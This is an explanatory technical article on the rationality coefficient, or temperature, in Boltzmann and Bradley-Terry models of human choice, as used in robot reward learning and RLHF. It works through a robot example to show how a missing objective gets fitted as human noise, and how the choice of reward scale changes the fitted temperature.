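# Fitted Rationality Temperature and Missing Objectives in Learning from Human Feedback

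## What the temperature does in a model of human choice

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods in which a machine infers what people want from what they choose, demonstrate or correct, so nobody has to specify the goal in full beforehand. Robots learn this way when people guide the robots' arms by hand, and language models when people pick the better of two answers. People are inconsistent, so most of these methods include a model of human error. In the most common model, a single number sets how much error to expect. This number can be written as the rationality coefficient, β, or as its reciprocal, the temperature, T = 1/β. A low β, and so a high temperature, describes a person whose choices look close to random.

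*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where this number matters. A robot arm is moving near a woman, and she pushes it away because she wants it to keep farther from her body. The robot's software tracks the arm's distance to the table but has no concept of distance to people. Her push also happens to change the arm's height above the table, so a standard learning algorithm wrongly infers that she wants the arm lower, and it lowers the arm's path for the rest of the task. To avoid the mistake, the algorithm would have to treat the push as something its goals cannot explain, and a standard model can do that only through its noise parameter, by counting the push as random.

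### Reward, hypotheses and noisy choice

A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. For a robot, the outcome is usually a trajectory, the path the arm takes over time; for a language model, it is an answer to a prompt. The learner does not observe the person's reward function, so it searches a hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can consider. The robot's hypothesis space contains every way of weighting a short list of features, such as distance to the table, so none of its hypotheses can include a feature that isn't on the list.

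To get from behaviour to reward, the learner also needs a rule for how someone with a given reward function would act. The usual rule is the Boltzmann-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a set of options 𝒞 essentially as

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

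At β = 0, every exponential equals 1 and all options are equally likely. As β increases, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In between, the modeled person mostly chooses well, but makes mistakes more often when the options are close in value.

With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(A)) leaves the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

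$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For a reward difference of 1, it gives these probabilities:

| β | T | Chance of choosing the better option | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 |
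| 10 | 0.1 | 99.995% | about 22,000 to 1 |

The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so a value of β has no meaning until the units of reward are fixed.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model by assuming that a person settles for good enough. If all we know is that the person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average, the least committal distribution that fits, meaning the one with maximum entropy, is the Boltzmann distribution. A larger shortfall means a lower β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), which calls the formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, derives it from axioms. Better options must be more likely, and the ratio between the probabilities of two options must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. Because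 these ratios must multiply consistently across three options, the only increasing functions that satisfy the axioms are exponentials.

That proof needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies the ratio axiom, so for pairwise data the logistic shape is an assumption that the data may contradict. Pitis points out that the axiom about menus also fails when options resemble one another. The argument concerns how an artificial agent ought to choose, so it is not evidence about how people choose.

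### One formula for several kinds of feedback

The most obvious use of the model is for comparisons, where a person sees two options and picks one. Jeon and colleagues showed that it also applies to many other kinds of feedback, provided the designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, perhaps without noticing, and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour.

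For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, and her choice is the one she showed. For a correction, the options are all the pushes she could have given, and the grounding is the path the arm would follow after each push. Switching the robot off can also be treated as a choice between stopping it now and letting it finish. Nobody observes these implicit option sets, so the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess will make the inferred reward wrong too.

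Corrections need one extra ingredient, because pushing a robot takes effort. Bobu and colleagues model the probability of a push u as

$$P(u) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,[\,\text{cost}(\xi_u) + \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2\,]\big)$$

where ξ_u is the path that results from the push, cost is reward with the sign reversed, and λ sets how much the person minds the effort. Under this model a relevant push should be an efficient one. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table pushes down; a hard sideways shove that also happens to lower it is a wasteful way to get the same result, and it makes sense only at a low β.

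### Fixing β and fitting it

The coefficient determines how strongly each piece of feedback affects the learner's estimate of the reward function. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally plausible at the start. Under the first, the option the person chose is better than the alternative by 1; under the second, it is worse by 1. By Bayes' rule, a single choice shifts the odds toward the first by a factor of exp(β). At β = 0.1 that factor is 1.1, so the odds barely change. At β = 10 it is about 22,000, so one choice makes the first candidate nearly certain.

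Researchers have often chosen β casually, despite its influence. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picked one value by rule of thumb and used it for every type of feedback. Later, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), the experimenters tuned β until about 95% of simulated answers agreed with the reward. This is reasonable in a simulation, where the experimenter decides how the simulated person behaves, but it doesn't help in choosing β for a real person.

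The alternative is to fit β to data. Ghosal and colleagues did this with a calibration phase, in which they told people what reward to pursue, collected their feedback, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable. For example, if the two options in every question differ in reward by 1 and a person picks the better one 60 times out of 100, the fitted β is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and the temperature is about 2.5.

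In their simulated grid worlds, four calibration rewards with five queries each were enough for the fitted β to perform about as well as the true one, and far better than β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The factor of 22,000 explains why, since at β = 10 a single accidental choice can make the right hypothesis look extremely unlikely, while at a low β the learner just needs more answers.

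In that calibration phase the experimenter knows the reward, so any remaining inconsistency comes from the person, or at least from their understanding of the task. In ordinary use nobody knows the reward, and the learner has to estimate r and β together from the same behaviour. The fitted β then describes how well the best available reward function explains that behaviour, which is different from the person's own consistency. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observe that most methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether any of them is correct. Letting β fall gives the learner a way to detect that none fits. When they simulated a flawless demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, for a robot with no feature representing that distance,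 the fit put most of its weight on the lowest values of β even though the demonstration contained no human error.

### The same model inside language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the two-option formula on a much larger scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, but the Bradley-Terry reward model remains the most common kind, and companies use it in live products. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot pipeline whose reward models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

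In the reward-modelling step, annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and adjust the network to reduce the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, this loss is 0.31; if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between the two answers. Only differences in score matter, so adding 5 points to every answer's score changes no prediction.

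This loss has no β. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also left it out when they trained game-playing agents and simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. A network can scale its own scores, so noise in the labels affects the size of the score gaps instead of appearing as a separate temperature. Some recent work makes the temperature explicit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) constrains the reward weights to add up to 1 and gives the model a separate temperature. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits T after training, on 11,026 held-out pairs, and divides every score gap by it.

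### Calibration, label flips and misspecification

Fitting T after training can improve calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Across the pairs where a calibrated reward model gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators prefer it about 70% of the time. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) explains that, for classifiers, dividing by T makes predictions softer or sharper but doesn't change the predicted winner. A reward model that ranks two answers in the wrong order therefore still does so after T is fitted, though perhaps with less confidence.

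A label flip is a reversal that happens with some fixed probability ε, whatever the reward difference: a misread question, a click on the wrong button. Boltzmann noise behaves differently, because it fades as the choice gets easier. With flips added, the two-option model becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

Christiano and colleagues included an equivalent term. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because human raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so ε is 5% and the predicted agreement cannot exceed 95%. A model without this term has to fit such mistakes some other way, most likely with a lower β.

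Misspecification means that the true process behind the feedback lies outside the learner's model. A missing objective is one kind, in which the person cares about something that no reward function in the hypothesis space represents, such as distance to people in the robot example. Another kind can occur even in a large neural network that represents far more than a handful of features. If the network gives each answer a single score, it cannot represent two annotators who want opposite things.

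### A warning about notation

Some papers write the parameter as a temperature, and others as its inverse, the rationality coefficient. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes choice probabilities proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the long-run value of an action. Most other papers multiply by β, but here β is a divisor and therefore a temperature. The person becomes perfectly rational as β approaches 0 and completely random as it grows. The β = 2 in the paper's experiments corresponds to T = 2, or a rationality coefficient of 0.5. Other papers write α for the coefficient. *The Missing Coefficients* uses τ for temperature, but in Liu and colleagues τ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to its starting point, which is unrelated to human error.

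### Two readings of a high temperature

Human feedback contains plenty of noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are judgments made under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. If a high temperature reflects only this noise, more labels will average it out. But if the cause is a missing objective, more labels of the same kind only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward, since no number of pushes can teach it about distance to people if its model has no way to represent that distance. The fitted temperature can be the same in both cases, so a high value alone doesn't show whether the person is noisy or the model is missing something.

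## How a missing objective becomes fitted noise

Suppose a robot is learning how a woman wants it to carry a cup. It shows her two routes at a time and she picks one. She cares how close the cup stays to the table, and she cares twice as much how far it stays from her body. The robot can measure the cup's distance to the table, but it has no feature for distance to her. This example has only two features and one number to fit, but it shows how a clear preference can look random.

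### A choice problem with one feature missing

List each pair so that the route closer to the table comes first, and write that difference as a = +1. Let b = +1 if the first route also keeps the cup farther from her body, and b = −1 if it brings the cup nearer. Both cases are equally common, and distance to the table gives no hint about which one applies. The true difference in reward between the routes is a + 2b, and her true β is 1, so the Bradley-Terry model gives these probabilities:

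| b | True reward difference | Chance she picks the first route |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | σ(3) = 95.3% |
| −1 | −1 | σ(−1) = 26.9% |

The robot's records don't include b. They show only how often she picks the route closer to the table, which is the average of the two probabilities, 61.1%.

The robot's reward function gives one point for being closer to the table, so only β is left to fit. This is a legitimate way to set up what economists call a logit model. As Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, such a model identifies utility only up to scale, so an analyst can fix one feature's weight and estimate the scale. The best-fitting β is ln(0.611/0.389), or 0.45. The temperature rises from 1 to 2.2, although she is no more careless than before.

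With this β the model predicts that she will pick the first route 61% of the time, and she does. Someone who cared only about the table and had a true β of 0.45 would produce the same record. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.45 rather than 1 as its standard error falls from about 0.2 after 100 pairs to about 0.02 after 10,000. Asking her about the same pair twice could separate the two explanations, since b would be the same both times.

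### Why the best fit lowers β

Maximum likelihood chooses the β that makes the observed choices most probable. That is the same as minimising the average loss, where the loss on each choice is −ln of the probability the model gave it. If she picks the first route, the loss is −ln σ(β), which is close to zero at a high β. If she picks the second, the loss is larger by exactly β. A confident model therefore gains very little from being right and pays heavily for being wrong, and here it is wrong in 39% of pairs:

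| β | Predicted chance of the first route | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.45 | 61.1% | 0.668 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.703 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.216 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 3.892 |

Her true β of 1 predicts her choices worse than a coin toss would. It would be the right value if the robot's reward function were right, but with the wrong reward function it overestimates how often she takes the first route.

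The average loss splits into two parts. One is the entropy of her choices, 0.668, which is the same whatever β is. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed frequency p and the predicted probability q:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when p and q match, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something that keeps happening approaches zero. Since β affects only the divergence, maximum likelihood picks the member of the model family with the smallest divergence from the truth, which statisticians call a projection.

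The same holds for wrong models in general. In a review of White's monograph on misspecification, the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that an analyst with a misspecified model can hope for convergence only to the best approximation in KL terms, not to the truth. That approximation may not be useful. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that its parameters may have no sensible meaning, particularly when the data contain outliers, because the KL divergence is very sensitive to them.

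In the running example, the divergence falls to zero because one adjustable number can always match one frequency. The robot accurately models how often she picks the route closer to the table but is wrong about why. A model that included b would have an average loss of 0.387, so omitting the feature adds about 0.28 to the loss per choice, and the robot can't calculate this increase without b.

The same projection can occur in language-model training. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each setting of the language model's parameters corresponds to an implicit reward function. They prove that DPO selects the implicit reward function whose choice probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the true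 ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data.

The weighting can cause the model to rank the best answer last. In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the language model has a single parameter, which can raise A only by lowering B. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, the best fit raises A and puts B last. This happens even with unlimited data from a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Because the model fits the common A–C pairs well, very little of the failure would show up as noise. Whether a missing objective raises the temperature therefore depends partly on which questions people answered.

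### The general result on omitted variables

The drop from 1 to 0.45 comes from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. Her log-odds of picking the first route are 3 in half the pairs and −1 in the other half, which average to 1, the correct coefficient. But the robot records choices, so it can only average probabilities, and the log-odds of the average probability are 0.45. The logistic curve flattens near the top, so the pairs where she is almost certain raise the average less than they would if probability rose linearly with log-odds.

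Biostatisticians call this the noncollapsibility of the odds ratio. *Making apples from oranges* sets up an artificial trial in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10, and the patients also differ in a covariate that shifts their log-odds by anywhere from −10 to 10. If the analyst leaves out the covariate, the odds ratio comes out at about 1.6, however large the trial. Random assignment rules out confounding, so the drop comes entirely from averaging over the patients. Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that risk ratios, which compare probabilities instead of odds, are collapsible and so avoid this problem.

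Economists usually describe the effect as noise, using models in which an option's utility is the sum of a part the analyst can describe and a random term. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020) write in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* that this term reflects the impossibility of fully capturing the choice context. An omitted feature becomes part of the random term. The standard logit fixes the size of that term, so it accounts for the added noise by shrinking the other coefficients.

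Researchers who learn rewards from preferences use the same formula but tend to interpret the noise as human error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that standard methods treat β as the overall noisiness of the feedback, which assumes that departures from the reward are uniformly random rather than systematic.

With several modelled features, an independent omitted influence shrinks all their coefficients by roughly the same factor, so it looks much like a fall in β, which scales them all equally. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, demonstrate this with simulated social networks in which 50 people form and drop ties between two observations. Their choices depend partly on a random property of each pair that is unrelated to the rest of the network. Leaving that property out of the fitted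 model lowered the coefficient for returning a tie by 22.6%, on average over 107 runs, and the coefficient for closing triangles, as when someone befriends a friend's friend, by 23.7%. The parameter for how often people get the chance to change a tie rose by 43%. So the misfit can affect other free parameters as well as the noise scale.

For binary choices there is a convenient approximation. If the omitted term is independent of the modelled features and normally distributed, with standard deviation s in logit units (that is, after multiplying by the true β), then

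$$\beta_{\text{fitted}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,s^2}}$$

Matthews and Badi (2014) derive this in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*. They replace the logistic curve σ(z) with the cumulative normal curve Φ(0.588z), which has nearly the same shape. Because the variances of independent normal variables add, averaging Φ(0.588z) over a normal omitted term with standard deviation s gives the same curve stretched sideways by √(1 + 0.588²s²), or about √(1 + 0.35s²).

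The formula was checked against samples of two million simulated cases. With a true coefficient of 0.5 and an omitted term with s ≈ 0.87, the formula predicted a fitted coefficient of 0.446, and the simulation produced 0.433. At s ≈ 3.5, the formula predicted 0.220, and the simulation produced 0.206.

The formula does much worse on the running example, where s = 2. It predicts a β of 0.65, but the exact value is 0.45. The prediction is off because 2b is always +2 or −2 rather than normally distributed. If the omitted term were normal with the same standard deviation, it would be smaller in magnitude than the modelled difference of 1 in about 38% of pairs, and in those pairs the table would still determine which route was better. In the example that never happens when the two features conflict, so the table has less influence on her choices. Matthews and Badi also discuss an older approximation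 that doesn't require a normal distribution but assumes that the modelled coefficient is small. It gives 0.42, which is much closer. They found the opposite error for heavy-tailed or skewed distributions, where large omitted effects shrink the coefficient less than the normal formula predicts. The formula is useful for judging whether an omission could matter, but it isn't reliable for working backwards from a fitted β to the size of what is missing.

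A ten-year Mayo Clinic trial randomly assigned 312 patients with a liver disease to a drug or a placebo. Matthews and Badi use it to illustrate a realistic amount of shrinkage. Treating a model with five laboratory measurements as the truth, they calculated that omitting all five would shrink the estimated treatment coefficient to about 75% of its correct value. Including just one of them, bilirubin, would cut the error from about 25% to about 7%.

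All of this assumes that the omitted influence is independent of the modelled features. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) notes that if the two are correlated, the bias has no predictable sign. In a second experiment, Gotthardt and Steglich left out people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves, which becomes correlated with returned ties as the network develops. The coefficient for returning ties rose by about an eighth. Similarly, if routes near the table usually kept the cup away from the woman as well, the robot would attribute both effects to the table, and the fitted β could even exceed 1.

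### Why Bayesian updating raises no alarm

A robot that keeps a probability for every hypothesis, instead of a single best estimate, can still become almost certain of one of them. Suppose it fixes β at 1 and considers two hypotheses, that she wants the cup nearer the table or farther away. Each time she chooses the first route, the odds in favour of "nearer" are multiplied by e, or about 2.7, and each time she chooses the second, they are divided by e. After 100 pairs in which she picks the first route 61 times, the odds are e²², about 3.6 billion to 1.

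The robot is now practically certain of "nearer", yet both hypotheses predict her choices worse than a coin flip does. The average loss is 0.70 for "nearer", 0.92 for "farther" and 0.69 for a coin flip. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the set with each other, so "nearer" wins easily even though it predicts poorly.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general form. After n observations, the probability of a hypothesis θ is approximately proportional to

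$$p(\theta)\,\exp\!\big(-n\,[\,d(\theta) - d^*\,]\big)$$

where p(θ) is its prior probability, d(θ) is its KL divergence from the truth per observation, and d* is the smallest divergence in the hypothesis space. Only the difference matters. If every hypothesis were worse by the same amount, d(θ) and d* would rise together and the probabilities wouldn't change at all. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove under general conditions that the probability gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, even when the truth lies outside the model. So the robot's growing certainty is what the theory predicts, and it carries no information about the size of d*.

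An obvious repair is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi argue that this is a substantial change, because someone has to specify what data the catch-all predicts before Bayes' rule can use it, and including it can greatly alter the other conclusions. Suppose the designer makes it predict coin tosses. After 1,000 pairs with 611 choices of the first route, the coin-toss hypothesis beats "nearer" by about 9,000 to 1. But a coin toss is the Boltzmann model at β = 0, so the robot has gone from certainty about the table to treating her choices as random, and it still has no hypothesis about her body.

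Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking the fitted model as a separate step, by simulating new data from it and comparing them with the real data. With β fixed at 1, this check detects the mismatch in the running example, because the model would produce about 73 choices of the first route in 100, give or take 4, and she made 61. Once the robot fits β, the model also produces about 61, so the check passes, and these records can show no other discrepancy.

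When a robot estimates the reward and β together, as Bobu and colleagues propose, the evidence of misfit shows up in β. Interpreting β is the hard part in the running example, because 0.45 is also an ordinary value for a careless person.

### What is lost when the misfit counts as noise

To see what the robot gets wrong, list the four kinds of route that make up the pairs, with one point for being near the table and two for being far from her:

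| Route | True reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near the table, far from her | 3 | 1 |
| Far from the table, far from her | 2 | 0 |
| Near the table, near her | 1 | 1 |
| Far from the table, near her | 0 | 0 |

The robot scores the best route the same as one that is worse by 2, although she would pick the better one 88% of the time. It also scores the route worth 1 above the route worth 2. If it picks the highest-scoring route and breaks ties at random, it gets an average true reward of 2 when all four routes are available, compared with 1.5 for choosing at random. When only the two middle routes are available, it always chooses the worse one. Lowering β doesn't change the order of the rewards, so the robot stays near the table just as often.

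Treating her choices as noisy also misrepresents her mistakes. She errs in 39% of pairs by the robot's reward, but in only 16% by her own. The apparent errors are far from random, since 94% of them happen when the route nearer the table would bring the cup closer to her. A model with a constant β spreads them evenly over all the pairs, which discards the pattern that would have pointed to the missing feature.

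A related problem affects preference data for language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, an answer might contain a serious error that takes careful checking to find. Raters who miss it will split close to 50–50, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices will assign the two answers similar rewards. Xing attributes this to limited attention, not a missing objective, so the raters hold the relevant standard but fail to apply it. The effect on the fitted reward is similar, because a large difference in value has little effect on the choices.

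Xing shows that this can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In a version of Xing's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer the best answer to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer the middle answer to the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. No single set of scores fits all three percentages. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the middle answer first.

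This happens because the fit favors answers that win by large margins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model, including missing features like b and differences between annotators. It proves that preference learning averages over hidden context according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. In Xing's example, the best answer beats a randomly chosen rival 60% of the time and the middle answer does so 64% of the time, so the middle answer ranks first. More labels would make the estimates of those percentages more precise but wouldn't change the ranking.

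## Fixing the reward scale before reading the temperature

The robot in the running example fitted β = 0.45 because its designer gave one point for a route closer to the table. With two points, the best fit would have been 0.23, and the temperature would have been 4.4 instead of 2.2. With a tenth of a point, β would have been 4.5. In every case the robot predicts that the woman will pick the first route 61% of the time. The predictions depend only on the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves them unchanged, and no amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

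In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study how to infer payoffs from the moves of two opposing players who make Boltzmann-style errors. They point out that a careful player in a low-stakes game looks just like a careless player in a high-stakes one. The woman's record is ambiguous in the same way. She may care about the table but choose carelessly, or care only slightly about it and choose carefully. Or she may have a second concern that the robot can't represent.

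### Ways to fix the scale

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the designer can require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, a convention called unit norm. Bobu and colleagues used it in their robot experiments. The weights then describe only the relative importance of the features, and β represents their overall strength. Virk and colleagues apply the convention by first estimating the ratio of the weights to the temperature by least squares, then calculating the temperature from the length of the resulting vector. The method works only if the features vary independently enough to determine every weight and the behaviour isn't completely random. If the behaviour is completely random, the ratio is zero and there is nothing to normalise.

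They also worked out that if the true weights have some other length, the fitted temperature is wrong by the same factor as the assumed length, while the relative weights are unaffected. In their simulated games the true temperature was 2, and they assumed lengths from a tenth of the true one to ten times it, so their formula gives fitted temperatures from 0.2 to 20. Unit norm assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall, so it can't measure how much someone cares, and a careful person who finds the whole task unimportant will look noisy.

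The choice of convention also affects how large the effect of a missing feature appears. Here is the woman under three conventions, first with both features in the model and then with only the table:

| Convention | Weights (table, body) | β with both features | β with the table only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for the table | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Unit norm | 0.447, 0.894 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.333, 0.667 | 3 | 0.45 |

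Although the predictions are identical in all three rows, leaving out the body feature cuts β by 55%, 80% or 85%, depending on the convention. A cutoff for a suspiciously low β under one convention therefore can't be used under another. β also depends on the units of the features. If the designer recorded distance to her body as +2 or −2 instead of +1 or −1, her two weights would be equal, and β under unit norm would be 1.41.

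*The Missing Coefficients* makes reward scores in different units comparable by standardising each score and then dividing every comparison by its largest score difference. This discards the size of the differences, so two nearly identical answers can get the same predicted probability as two very different answers whose score differences are in the same proportions. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted difference can never exceed 1. At a fixed temperature of 1, the model could predict only probabilities between 27% and 73%, so it has to fit the temperature to describe anyone more decisive.

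Another option is to anchor the reward to something of known value, usually money. If a dollar is worth one point, the temperature is in dollars. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person in every situation, and that they care about the anchor. If the woman had been indifferent to the table, a model anchored to it would give β = 0 however carefully she chose. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates a person's whole utility function and the scale of the errors together. This kind of utility has no natural zero or unit, so the fit needs a convention, such as 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best.

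The designer can also measure β separately, on a task with a known reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual Bradley-Terry model assumes a coefficient of 1, and that estimating the coefficient requires a calibration reward function, like those Ghosal and colleagues assigned. Suppose the designer shows the woman 100 pairs of routes and asks her to pick the one closer to the table, with one point for each correct pick, and she gets 73 right. Her β is then about 1, assuming she takes as much care over an assigned goal as over her own.

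But knowing her β is not enough to reveal the missing feature. If the robot keeps β at 1 and fits the table's weight to her ordinary choices, the weight comes out at 0.45. The robot concludes that she cares a little about the table, and it again predicts her choices correctly. The misfit now affects the fitted reward instead of β. It appears as a drop in β only if the designer also assumes that being closer to the table is worth as much to her in ordinary use as it was in the exercise.

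*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al.) shows that if several people share the same utilities, their choices identify the ratios between their rationality coefficients, even without calibrating the reward scale. Doubling the rewards halves everyone's β, so the ratios stay the same. The ratios show who is noisier than whom, but they may not reveal a feature missing for everybody, because its absence can lower every β at once.

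### Why a wrong temperature often does no harm

It is easy to overlook the scale, because many learners behave the same way whatever temperature they assume. Milli and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 5, for a robot that fits reward weights θ to a person's orders and then takes the action with the highest score. Let T₀ be the person's true temperature and T′ the one the robot assumes. The likelihood depends only on θ/T, so the same ratio fits best whatever the robot assumes. To recover the weights, the robot multiplies that ratio by T′ instead of T₀, which gives

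$$\hat\theta' = \frac{T'}{T_0}\,\hat\theta$$

where θ̂ is the estimate it would have reached with the right temperature. Every action's score changes by the same positive factor, so the best action is still the best. They suggest that this may explain why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to maximum likelihood with the temperature fixed at 1, works well in practice.

The theorem's second part is that a Bayesian robot, which acts on its average belief about θ, lacks this protection. Its prior is over θ itself, and the assumed temperature determines how quickly evidence can overturn that prior. Suppose the robot initially believes, at odds of 9 to 1, that the woman wants the cup farther from the table, and she then picks the nearer route once. If the robot assumes β = 1, her choice divides the odds by 2.7, and the robot still takes the cup farther away. If it assumes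 β = 3, her choice divides the odds by 20, and the robot now favours "nearer" at about 2 to 1. The maximum-likelihood robot would choose "nearer" with either value of β.

The proof of the first part depends on the weights being free to grow or shrink. A robot that fixes both the norm and β can't compensate for a wrong β. A robot that fixes only the norm and fits β can explain the data as well as one with unrestricted weights, because the two models are the same in different coordinates. The direction of the unrestricted weight vector gives the relative importance of the features, and its length gives β. The unit-norm β of 2.24 in the table is the length of the vector (1, 2). Fitting β alongside the free weights of a linear reward therefore can't improve the fit.

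In small samples, the length of the weight vector can also grow without limit. Milli and colleagues note that no maximum-likelihood estimate exists after a single order, because larger weights always make that order more probable, so they cap the norm. The same problem arises whenever the data contain no apparent mistakes. For example, the woman has an 8.5% chance of picking the first route in all of the first five pairs, and the best-fitting β is then infinite.

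Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will recover a reward that ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, provided the model is wrong only about the temperature. The temperature can be wrong by any amount, and the error can even depend on the reward. The reason is again that changing β has the same effect as rescaling the reward, which doesn't change the order. If the aim is only to find the best policies, the learner can be wrong about more than the temperature, as long as the person gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance.

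This tolerance of a wrong temperature is unusual. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) normalises reward functions and measures the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1, where two reward functions about 0.5 apart have almost nothing in common. A wrong temperature causes no error on this scale, but the discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, can cause an error of about 0.5 even when it is only slightly wrong.

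The designer of a maximum-likelihood robot can ignore the temperature without hurting the robot's performance, so good performance is not evidence that the temperature is right.

### When the reward can fit anything

A temperature can signal misfit only if there is behaviour that none of the allowed reward functions can explain. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the reward can be any function of the current state, the action and the next state. Every policy π that gives all actions a positive probability is then Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so the only policies left unexplained are those that give some action zero probability.

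Constructing that reward takes two steps. First, set the long-run value of each action to

$$Q(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

so that exp(βQ) returns the observed probabilities. Then subtract from each action's value the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This works for any positive β, so the data can't be used to distinguish one value from another.

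In the cup example, a robot could instead give every pair of routes its own adjustable reward difference. After enough repetitions it could match the 95.3% and the 26.9% exactly, with differences of 3 and −1 at β = 1 or of 0.3 and −0.1 at β = 10. This robot doesn't represent the woman's body either, yet its fit leaves no error for the temperature to account for. The original robot's β fell only because its reward depended on the table alone.

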